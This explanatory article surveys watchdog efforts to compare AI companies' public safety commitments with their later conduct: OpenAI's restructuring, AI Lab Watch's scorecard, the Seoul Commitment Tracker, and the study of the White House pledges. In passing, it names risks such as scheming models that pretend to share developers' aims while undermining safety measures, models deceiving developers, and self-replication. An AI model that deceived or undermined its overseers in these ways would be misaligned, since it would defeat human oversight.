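# Watchdog dossiers on AI companies' past commitments

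## What these records are and who makes them

Since 2024, a handful of small nonprofits, individual researchers and university groups have collected AI companies' public promises and compared them with what the companies did afterwards. A commitment (or pledge, or promise) is any public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, whether or not it is legally enforceable. A compilation is a published collection of commitments and what the companies did after making them. Many compilations come from watchdogs, which are outside groups that monitor the companies and publish what they find, usually hoping to change how the companies behave.

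Two statements by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are a simple example. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) said it had designed the new arm to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of other stakeholders and a stated public benefit.

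The two texts show a move from ranking the mission first to balancing it against other interests. OpenAI published both, so anyone can see the change without a leak. A compiler's basic service is to remember the first text when the second appears nearly six years later, find the exact wording, and keep a dated copy in case the page changes.

Pairing a company's assurance with its later conduct can also mislead if the compilation omits a reservation the company made at the time. In the 2019 post, OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", and it can argue that it did no more than that. Its stated reasons have some weight. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024, it said that large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI and that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares.

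OpenAI changed its structure several times between these dates and afterwards. It began as a nonprofit in December 2015. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Under the December 2024 plan, the new corporation would have run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the board revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control and ordinary stock would replace the capped returns (OpenAI, 2025). The company completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new corporation and held 26% of it at closing, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the rest.

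### Archives, trackers, scorecards and accusations

Compilations take four main forms. One is the archive, which gathers documents, quotations and reports about one or more companies and leaves most of the comparing to the reader. The OpenAI Files, which two watchdogs published in June 2025, is an archive, though they also use it to argue a case.

A tracker follows one set of commitments across several companies, and its makers intend to update it. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, built the Seoul Commitment Tracker to check which companies had done what they promised at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A tracker makes companies easy to compare because they all signed the same text, but it goes out of date quickly if its makers stop updating it.

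Scorecards turn the evidence into points or grades. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight pledges from 2023. They used only what the companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose marks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute's July 2026 index gave Anthropic the top mark, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The grades and this finding should be read separately, because a company that promised little can earn a poor grade without breaking its word.

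The last form is the formal accusation, in which the accuser argues that a specific act broke a specific rule and asks an authority or the public to treat it as a breach. OpenAI faced such an accusation in 2026 over its model GPT-5.3-Codex. An accusation needs more precise evidence than an archive does, and an error in it does more harm to the person who made it.

### Kinds of commitment

Founding statements are the broadest promises and the hardest to check. When it launched, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Most of that is an aim, and reasonable people can disagree for years about whether a company still pursues it. OpenAI also made a more definite promise in the same announcement, to share any patents it had with the world.

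A one-off pledge concerns a single sum, action or date. On the day OpenAI's restructuring closed, its board chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the technology's risks. An outsider can in principle add up the grants and compare the total with $25 billion. But Taylor gave no deadline, so slow spending alone would not break the pledge.

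Companies have also made joint pledges to governments. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More companies signed later. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Because governments and companies negotiate such texts, the wording tends to be general, and each company can read it in its own favour.

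A safety framework is more detailed. A company uses it to set out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies that had done so. People compiling a dossier can check a company's conduct against the thresholds and procedures in its framework, but the company writes the framework alone and can change it.

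California gave some of these frameworks legal force with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It applies most heavily to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

- write and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and comply with it
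- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days together with a justification
- publish, no later than the release of a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

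A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty, but a watchdog that believes it has found a breach can publish its evidence and send it to the Attorney General. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report violations.

SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It does not cover a promise to share patents or to keep a nonprofit in charge. Each company still sets its own standard and may lower it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, although the law's other duties remain. But a company that publishes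 one framework and follows another now risks a penalty.

### When a promise counts as broken

To judge fairly whether a company broke a promise, a compiler has to know who made it and with what authority, its exact words, any conditions or right to revise it, and what the company did later. Compilers and their critics have disagreed over each of these.

The dispute over safety testing in Britain depended on who had announced the agreement. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a "landmark" agreement between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The following year the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models with Britain's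 AI Safety Institute before release, citing reporting by Politico.

The document behind the announcement is much weaker than the speech. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, reports that political and industry leaders "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together. In it, no named company commits to handing over a model before release. Officials and companies may also have had a private understanding, but neither side released a text. When readers pressed the point, a writer of the newsletter conceded that the companies had probably violated the spirit of a verbal agreement but had not violated any specific written commitment, and revised the article's opening to set out the evidence more clearly. That conclusion seems right, because a politician's account of what companies agreed to is evidence of a promise, but weaker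 evidence than the companies' own words.

The exact wording of a commitment matters because the definition of a single term can determine much of what it requires. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they asked Google to define "deployment" as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish future reports on a set timeline. Without that definition, a company can date deployment from some later stage, publish its report after the public has begun using the model, and still claim to have kept its word. That same year, OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.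 SB 53 leaves less room for interpretation because it defines "frontier model" by the amount of computing used in training and "deploy" by third-party access.

Some promises have conditions that can end them without anyone breaking them. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended their pledges to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Whether a state law such as SB 53 meets that description is debatable. Other conditions depend on competitors. In a post about commitments, AI Lab Watch, a one-person monitoring project, recommended that companies promise some costly safety measures only if they are assured that every other leading company will take them too. It also asked companies to distinguish their plans from binding commitments. Compilers need to make the same distinction, since a company that changes a plan has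 not necessarily broken a promise.

Finally, later conduct means what the company did, so an announced plan doesn't count until the company acts on it. OpenAI's 2019 assurance is a good test. Two of the company's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote it, so their authority is hardly in doubt, and it plainly ranks the mission above returns. The right to update the "implementation" covers a change of legal form. It is harder to argue that this right also covers changing the ranking, since OpenAI called itself "legally and personally" committed to the mission however the world evolved.

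But a compiler who recorded a broken promise in December 2024 would have been too early, because OpenAI never carried out that plan as announced. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, contrasts the outcome with the original proposal, which envisaged an entirely separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. The nonprofit kept control. However, OpenAI now describes its mission and its commercial success as advancing together, which is a weaker assurance than putting the mission first. The critics have a reasonable case on that narrower point.

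### The main compilers

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024. He had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two groups in the animal and food movement, and he took his method from campaigns against battery cages. Those campaigners threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations, and nearly all large American food companies promised to switch to cage-free eggs. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) proposed using the same method on AI companies, singling out those furthest behind on safety and pressing them to catch up. He preferred regulation but thought it was coming too slowly. He acknowledged in a footnote that nobody yet knew how far the food companies would keep their promises. AI pledges raise the same problem, and The Midas Project later began checking whether companies kept them.

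The first campaign, in June 2024, targeted Cognition, a start-up that sold an autonomous coding agent named Devin. The campaign had little to do with broken promises. Johnston could find no safety policy published by the company, and it had not answered his email. One reader of the launch post questioned the choice because Cognition seemed to be building on other companies' models, and the reader thought the companies training those models posed the greater danger. Johnston largely agreed about the danger but replied that a new group had to start with a company small enough to feel the pressure. Another reader complained that the group's website did not show who ran it, so visitors could not rule out that a competitor was behind the campaign. Johnston pointed to the public filings that nonprofits must make and to the need to protect contributors' privacy.

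Cognition responded to the campaign by releasing an acceptable use policy, but Johnston did not think the campaign had been strong enough so far. In a later fundraising appeal, The Midas Project reported that it had spent less than $25,000, had one full-time employee, and had no strong record of changing companies' safety practices. It had also built a tool that monitors changes to AI companies' policies, which was closer to its later work than the Cognition campaign was. The group still combines research with advocacy. Its website says that when it finds a company has backtracked, it documents the gap and then publicly presses for a correction.

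The Tech Oversight Project, which published The OpenAI Files jointly with The Midas Project, works mainly on American technology policy, including antitrust and online safety. The Tech Oversight Project's *About Us* describes its methods as research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics". Its press releases are therefore likely to be partisan, and it is worth checking the documents they cite separately from the language around them.

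Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch on his own. He writes that he worries about future AI causing an existential catastrophe, and he collected public information on what companies were doing to prevent one. In May 2024 he added a page listing companies' commitments, separate from his scorecard. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

All three want companies to behave differently, which is a reason to check their work and no reason to dismiss it. The same questions apply to every compilation:

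- What did the compiler count as a promise? A list that mixes aims, plans and firm undertakings will find more breaches than one that includes only the last.
- Where did the evidence come from? Anyone can check a company's own published text, while an anonymous account depends on the person who relays it.
- Could the company reply, and did the compiler publish the answer?
- How did the compiler correct errors, and can a reader see what changed?
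- Who paid? The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. That excludes one conflict of interest, though donors of other kinds may have views of their own.
- Who used the result? A compilation may reach a regulator, a court or a journalist, or it may have no readers beyond the people who already agreed with it.

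## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's list of promises and scorecard

AI Lab Watch went online on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated, and added that it "is just me". Michael Keenan did most of the web development and friends gave advice, but Stein-Perlman chose the criteria and did the scoring himself. He was spending most of his time on the project.

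Stein-Perlman originally wanted the site to attract attention. A few weeks before the launch he realised it probably would not, and he launched it largely to learn from readers whether to continue and what the site should be for. One reader suggested a simpler version that people would share widely. He replied that it would need a credible organisation behind it, recognisable experts doing the scoring, and criteria more people could agree with. He expected someone else to produce a version like that soon.

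Stein-Perlman added a page of companies' commitments in May 2024, and by July he had added pages on their policy advocacy and integrity. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one made from scratch, on a site designed with help from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. In September 2025 he posted a notice that he no longer maintained the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. His blog stopped the same month. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in a newsletter directory, showed no new posts nine months later.

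The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is close to what he had predicted. The institute gives companies letter grades in six areas, publishes its grading sheets, and surveys the companies, with sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies alone. The index does not replace his list of commitments, which has aged better than his scores. A promise from 2023 still has the same wording, but a score from September 2025 describes models and practices that the companies have since replaced.

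### Two separate products

Stein-Perlman's commitments page listed what companies had said they would do about AI safety and extreme risks, with links to the statements. His scorecard used public information to compare what companies were doing with what he thought they should do. When he announced the commitments page, he said it was "not connected to the scorecard", so a low score did not necessarily mean that a company had broken a promise.

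The scorecard's security category shows the difference between missing a recommendation and breaking a promise. Stein-Perlman thought companies should prepare to protect their code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even against the world's most capable hackers, by the time AI greatly speeds up research. In July 2025 he gave OpenAI 0% in this category and Anthropic 3%. OpenAI's score is evidence that it had missed his recommendation, but to show a broken promise he would also have needed a statement in which OpenAI committed to that level of security. A company can respond to a missed recommendation by arguing that the recommendation is wrong or too expensive, but if it is accused of breaking a promise, it has to argue about the wording, the conditions or the facts.

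A company can also keep a promise and still do little. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Stein-Perlman on the pledges companies had made to the Biden administration a year earlier. One was to offer "bug bounties", which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that excluded important problems, such as getting a model to help with misuse. Stein-Perlman said the pledge was so vague that such a programme "arguably complies". Yet the same article listed OpenAI's exclusion of model flaws from its bounty as a failure to meet the commitment. These two judgments are hard to reconcile, and "arguably complies" fits the vague wording better.

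He had a stronger case on self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself. The White House pledges explicitly included testing for it, and he said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test, but said it assessed models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor.

Stein-Perlman had reasons for putting more effort into the scorecard than into policing promises. When a forum user proposed a "wall of shame" for companies that backtracked, he replied that it could discourage companies from making specific promises. He argued that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none. He was also less worried about clear violations than about safety policies so weak or vague that a company could comply with them and still be unsafe. This is a serious objection to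 any compilation that only counts breaches, since the companies that promised least would look best.

The integrity page, announced in July 2024 in *New page: Integrity*, came closest to a list of breaches. In it, he collected incidents in which companies appeared to have been dishonest or broken their word. He tried to add an overall judgment of each company but gave up, explaining that he had little confidence in his high-level judgments, especially those he could justify to others. He also warned that readers could easily read too much into a section's length. He gave DeepMind slight credit for mostly not having been caught lying or breaking promises, as far as he knew.

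### What he wanted companies to promise

Stein-Perlman thought that a company that has identified a good safety measure should take it, announce it and, where it matters, demonstrate that it is doing so. An announcement makes the company more likely to follow through, lets it take credit, and may lead competitors to do the same. Later compilers need the demonstration most, because without it an outsider often cannot tell whether the company kept its promise.

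He thought companies should make some commitments despite disagreement about the dangers of AI. A company that doubts a particular danger can promise to act if specified warning signs appear. For example, it could promise to strengthen security only once its models pass a certain test of hacking ability. Safety frameworks work roughly this way. For measures that make sense only if every leading company takes them, he wanted each company to explain what assurance about the others it would accept. This matters to anyone compiling a record of commitments, because a company that never says what would satisfy its condition can keep claiming it hasn't been met.

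### How the scoring worked

Stein-Perlman began with actions that companies could take to improve safety, such as testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. He turned these into criteria and judged each company on each one from public information. He grouped the criteria into seven categories and weighted them to give each company a percentage in every category, then weighted the categories to get a total. He based both sets of weights on how important he thought each item currently was for safety and how much the criteria could reveal about it.

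The AI Lab Watch scorecard of 13 July 2025 gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. Meta came next with 5%. The table breaks down the totals for DeepMind and OpenAI. A company's points in each category are its score multiplied by the category's weight. "Scheming" is when a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures.

| Category | Weight | DeepMind score | DeepMind points | OpenAI score | OpenAI points |
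|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 7.83 | 32% | 8.64 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 1.68 | 2% | 0.42 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 7.84 | 37% | 5.18 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0.48 | 5% | 0.60 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 13% | 1.04 | 32% | 2.56 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 1.56 | 0% | 0.00 |
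| Total | 100% | | 21.03 | | 17.40 |

More than a third of DeepMind's total came from safety research, which covers publishing research and helping outside researchers. Someone might reasonably think that this reveals little about how safely a company handles its own models, and that telling the public about incidents and risks matters more. Moving all 14 points of the research category's weight to sharing risk information would lower DeepMind to 15.0% and put OpenAI ahead at 16.7%, with no change in what either company did.

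Anthropic's lead depends much less on the weights. Anthropic would still come first after that change, with about 23%, and the top three would keep their order if all seven categories counted equally. Moving weight from risk assessment to planning would put DeepMind ahead of Anthropic only after about 24 of risk assessment's 27 points had moved. The scores within each category are also open to doubt. Stein-Perlman called both the scores and the weights "largely judgment calls" and wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

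### Criticism, corrections and replies

Readers questioned the numbers from the start. One of the most detailed critics, a commenter posting as Dan H, thought the 2024 scorecard was mainly about AI systems escaping human control, although Stein-Perlman had presented it as covering extreme risks in general. Dan H also found it odd that Microsoft scored 1% on risk assessment after signing the White House pledges, and objected that companies earned a lot of points for voluntary promises they could easily break. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful but said he disagreed with some of the facts.

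The last of those objections complicates the separation between the two products. The commitments page did not feed into the scores, but some of the 2024 criteria rewarded companies for making commitments. Another reader made the related objection that a company could earn points by saying it would do something later. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was hard to get right. He also conceded that some criteria required companies to keep their model weights private, contrary to his principle that a company with a good plan for future risks need not apply every safeguard to today's weaker models.

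The scorecard's security section was harder to fix. Dan H argued that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did, and mentioned its routine use of physical security keys. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture the difference. So the scorecard could mark a company down for not disclosing security work, even when it had good reason to keep that work private.

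When the new version came out in 2025, the argument about numbers returned. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they conveyed real information and that he knew of no better design. One of the site's designers added that the percentages helped visitors find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, would mean. The best available answer is that 100% would mean full marks on every criterion Stein-Perlman had chosen. It would not mean that the company was safe, since the criteria, as he said, were not exhaustive.

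Around the time of the launch, Stein-Perlman sent questions to several of the companies, though he failed to reach Microsoft. He asked Anthropic, for example, whether it considered itself bound by any past commitments about releasing models beyond those in its safety framework. After a week he had one reply, from someone who wrote in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions. He acknowledged that he had not tried hard to get answers and said he was not trying to shame anyone. A week is also a short time for a company to clear a statement with its lawyers.

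Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent corrections and clarified two of the company's policies. Stein-Perlman updated the site and raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48% under the old scorecard, but had not yet resolved every point Hatfield-Dodds raised. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then. Correcting the score was right, but it also gave an advantage to companies that engaged with Stein-Perlman. After a reader asked for the data, he made a spreadsheet and reported that some totals were a point higher than on the site, probably because the site rounded down.

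The site's readers were mainly people who already followed AI safety. Transformer and the blog Astral Codex Ten both cited it, and an index of Astral Codex Ten lists mentions in March and December 2025. The March mention concerned Stein-Perlman's argument that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors, might be powerless. When Stein-Perlman criticised xAI's safety framework in 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him and xAI did not reply.

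### Did companies promise Britain early access?

Stein-Perlman also doubted some accusations against the companies. He thought that OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research was much smaller than its admirers supposed. In the comments on his launch post, a reader raised Politico's April 2024 article about whether companies had promised Britain's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. He replied on 1 May that he suspected Politico was wrong and the companies had never made that promise. He added that DeepMind, the only company Politico credited with sharing a model, seemed to have given the institute only a version with safety training and filters already in place, which limits what testers can learn about the underlying model.

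The idea of early access predated the Bletchley Park summit. Sunak, then prime minister, said in June 2023 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would offer British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. In his November speech at Bletchley, which the UK government published, Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models. In a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) announced a "ground-breaking plan" for testing models before and after deployment.

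The UK government wrote in the weaker chair's statement that governments should see to external evaluations of models "developed within their countries". That wording would make American models mainly an American responsibility, although the statement also preserved other governments' duty to protect their citizens. Meta took a similar position when reporters asked about testing, arguing that as an American company it should only have to comply with American regulations.

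There is evidence on the other side. The institute (UK AISI) reported in February 2024, two months before the Politico article, that it had begun testing models before deployment. In a later statement, it referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and described "real engagement" from leading companies. Two participants in the online debate also gave accounts that nobody can check. One had heard from people working on AI policy, some of them at the institute, that the companies had made such commitments. The other had heard privately that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early, and that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to say more.

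The companies' silence is hard to interpret. One side argued that the companies must have known people believed they had made the promise, and should have corrected them. Others pointed out that a company cannot answer every rumour, and that denying this one would have meant publicly contradicting the prime minister during negotiations with the institute. Stein-Perlman later asked at least three companies whether they had committed to sharing models with the institute, and none gave him a substantive answer.

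This evidence makes it more likely that the companies gave private assurances about access, but it includes no promise that anyone can check, so the claim that they broke one remains unproven. In his questions to the companies, Stein-Perlman suggested that Sunak or Politico had "hallucinated" the promise. That suggestion also goes too far, because the government had been describing some form of early access since June 2023.

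The Center for AI Safety corrected such a claim in its newsletter but kept a conclusion that depended on it. It first wrote that leading companies "committed to sharing their models before deployment", and that sentence appears on a podcast page for the issue. The revised opening of the online article attributes the announcement to Sunak, but the article still concludes that the episode was "a strong signal" that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments.

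Access was still voluntary in 2026. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that Anthropic had withheld the model from the institute before release, after giving it a preview of an earlier Mythos model in April. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days before. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called on governments to make independent testing mandatory.

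## Grading shared pledges: the Seoul tracker and the White House study

Stein-Perlman graded companies against standards he had chosen himself. The Midas Project and a group of university researchers each picked one text that many companies had signed and graded every signatory on it. These companies had accepted the standard, but they can still dispute how the graders read the text, what evidence they counted and when they stopped looking. Those choices explain a good deal of the results.

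### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul pledges on 21 May 2024, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each pledged to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

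The text contains eight commitments, grouped under three outcomes: managing risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open with outsiders. Several of them set out what a company's framework should cover. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its most advanced models, including before releasing them
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable
- explain how it would choose and apply safeguards to keep risks below those thresholds
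- say what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all.

Two clauses soften these promises. A company may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the public benefit justifies. Companies' approaches also "may evolve", as long as they tell the public and give their reasons.

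The second clause clearly lets a company replace one test with a better one. It less clearly lets a company drop the promise to stop at a threshold, since it covers ways of reaching the outcomes and not the outcomes themselves. This matters because reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, as Axios reported. Whether any of them broke the Seoul pledge depends on what it replaced the old commitment with and whether it published its reasons.

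People who followed AI safety had mixed reactions to the pledges. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum user was tempted to call the pledges amazing but complained that people paid "almost no attention" to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Someone would have to read the new documents as they came out.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Johnston put the Seoul Commitment Tracker online on 10 February 2025, the first official day of the Paris summit, and announced it on LessWrong. He graded each company on the quality of its written commitments and, where he had evidence, on how it had carried them out. He gave no formula in the announcement for combining the two. He asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take".

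Nine days later, The Midas Project issued a press release that left out this caution. It announced that ten of the sixteen signatories had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, and the danger of models that deceive their developers.

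The figure of ten combines companies that published no framework with companies whose framework The Midas Project thought inadequate. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a separate list compiled around the same time, helps to tell them apart. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. These six companies match the number of Fs, although The Midas Project's release did not list who received them. If all six were among the ten, then four companies that had published a framework also fell short, including Meta and xAI.

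The charge is much stronger against Mistral than against Meta. Mistral had promised to publish a document by a certain date and had not done so, which anyone can check. Meta had published one, so a reader has to judge whether the document's contents satisfy the Seoul text.

The tracker also contained mistakes at launch. Replying to Johnston, a commenter posting as ryan_greenblatt pointed out that xAI did have a policy, contrary to the tracker, though he too had found it hard to locate. He added that the description of Google DeepMind's framework left out a recent update. xAI's draft is dated the day the tracker launched, so someone grading companies that day could easily miss it. But journalists at the summit are also most likely to see an error published that day.

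Johnston's most substantial criticism was of the conditions that companies had written into their frameworks. Meta promised certain protections against theft of its models only where they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston read this to mean that Meta would act when it suited its interests. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston found neither condition in the Seoul pledges and asked whether frameworks with such disclaimers fulfilled those pledges.

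Google has a reasonable defence. It argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society if only one company applies them, and Stein-Perlman had recommended conditional promises for such measures. The Seoul text also let each company choose its own safeguards. But Google did not explain how many competitors would have to act, or how closely they would have to match it, before it considered itself bound. It kept its promise to publish a framework but left itself free not to follow parts of it. As a modest remedy, Johnston suggested that companies label such measures as non-binding.

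A single letter grade does not show whether a company missed the deadline or published a weak document on time. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, later focused on the documents (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). They assessed the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. This is a better way to judge a framework's quality, but a company can do badly on it without having broken the Seoul pledge, which does not mention most of the criteria.

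### xAI's draft and its missed date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an eight-page draft on the day of the deadline. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development". That excluded every model it was then building.

The draft also set no firm thresholds. xAI listed tests it might use, such as one of practical virology skills, but gave the threshold for that test as "X% (e.g. 15%)" and left the others open in the same way. It acknowledged that its plans for preventing a loss of control over its models were not yet fully developed. It planned to release an updated version within three months, by 10 May.

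The Midas Project noticed when that date passed, and the press covered its blog post within days. *TechCrunch* reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* that xAI's official channels had not acknowledged the deadline. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, also credited the group. Both articles mistakenly placed the February summit in Seoul. This does not affect the missed date, but it obscures that xAI had promised a framework nine months before it published the draft.

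Journalists concentrated on the May date, but xAI had written only that it planned to publish by then, so missing it was not quite breaking a promise. The stronger complaint is that xAI had signed a pledge to set thresholds by the Paris summit in February, but brought placeholders instead. Its best defence is that a public draft is more useful than silence, and that it had at least named the tests it was considering, while Mistral had offered less.

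The version without the draft label is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months after xAI's own deadline. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released Grok 4 in the meantime without a system card. In the August document, xAI (2025) no longer limited the framework to models it had not begun to develop, but the opening still described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". By 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) had a differently organised framework, which sorts a model's behaviour into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both helpful and harmful uses.

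### How the White House study worked

xAI never signed the pledges that other companies made to the Biden White House, so it does not appear in the university study. Nine of the original Seoul signatories do. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored all sixteen companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

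The White House had written eight pledges without explaining what would count as keeping them. The researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, between two and seven for each pledge, and tied each question to a passage in the original. They split one pledge, which commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, into four questions. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their teams, which required a company to identify its team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

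Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every question, 480 decisions in all, and recorded a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four discussed the rest. Two people who gave points at random, at about the rate in the final results, would agree roughly half the time, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blamed many of the disagreements on the pledges' vague wording, which seems fair because a phrase like "protecting children" could mean several quite different things.

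The researchers accepted only information that companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. To supplement their manual search, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each question. Because that period starts before any company had signed, a point shows that a company acted consistently with its pledge, but not that the pledge changed its behavior.

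The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average score for each pledge and Meta's scores, because the Seoul tracker also assessed Meta.

| Pledge | Questions | Average | Meta |
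|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and flaws | 3 | 35% | 67% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 75% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 0% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 2 | 34% | 50% |
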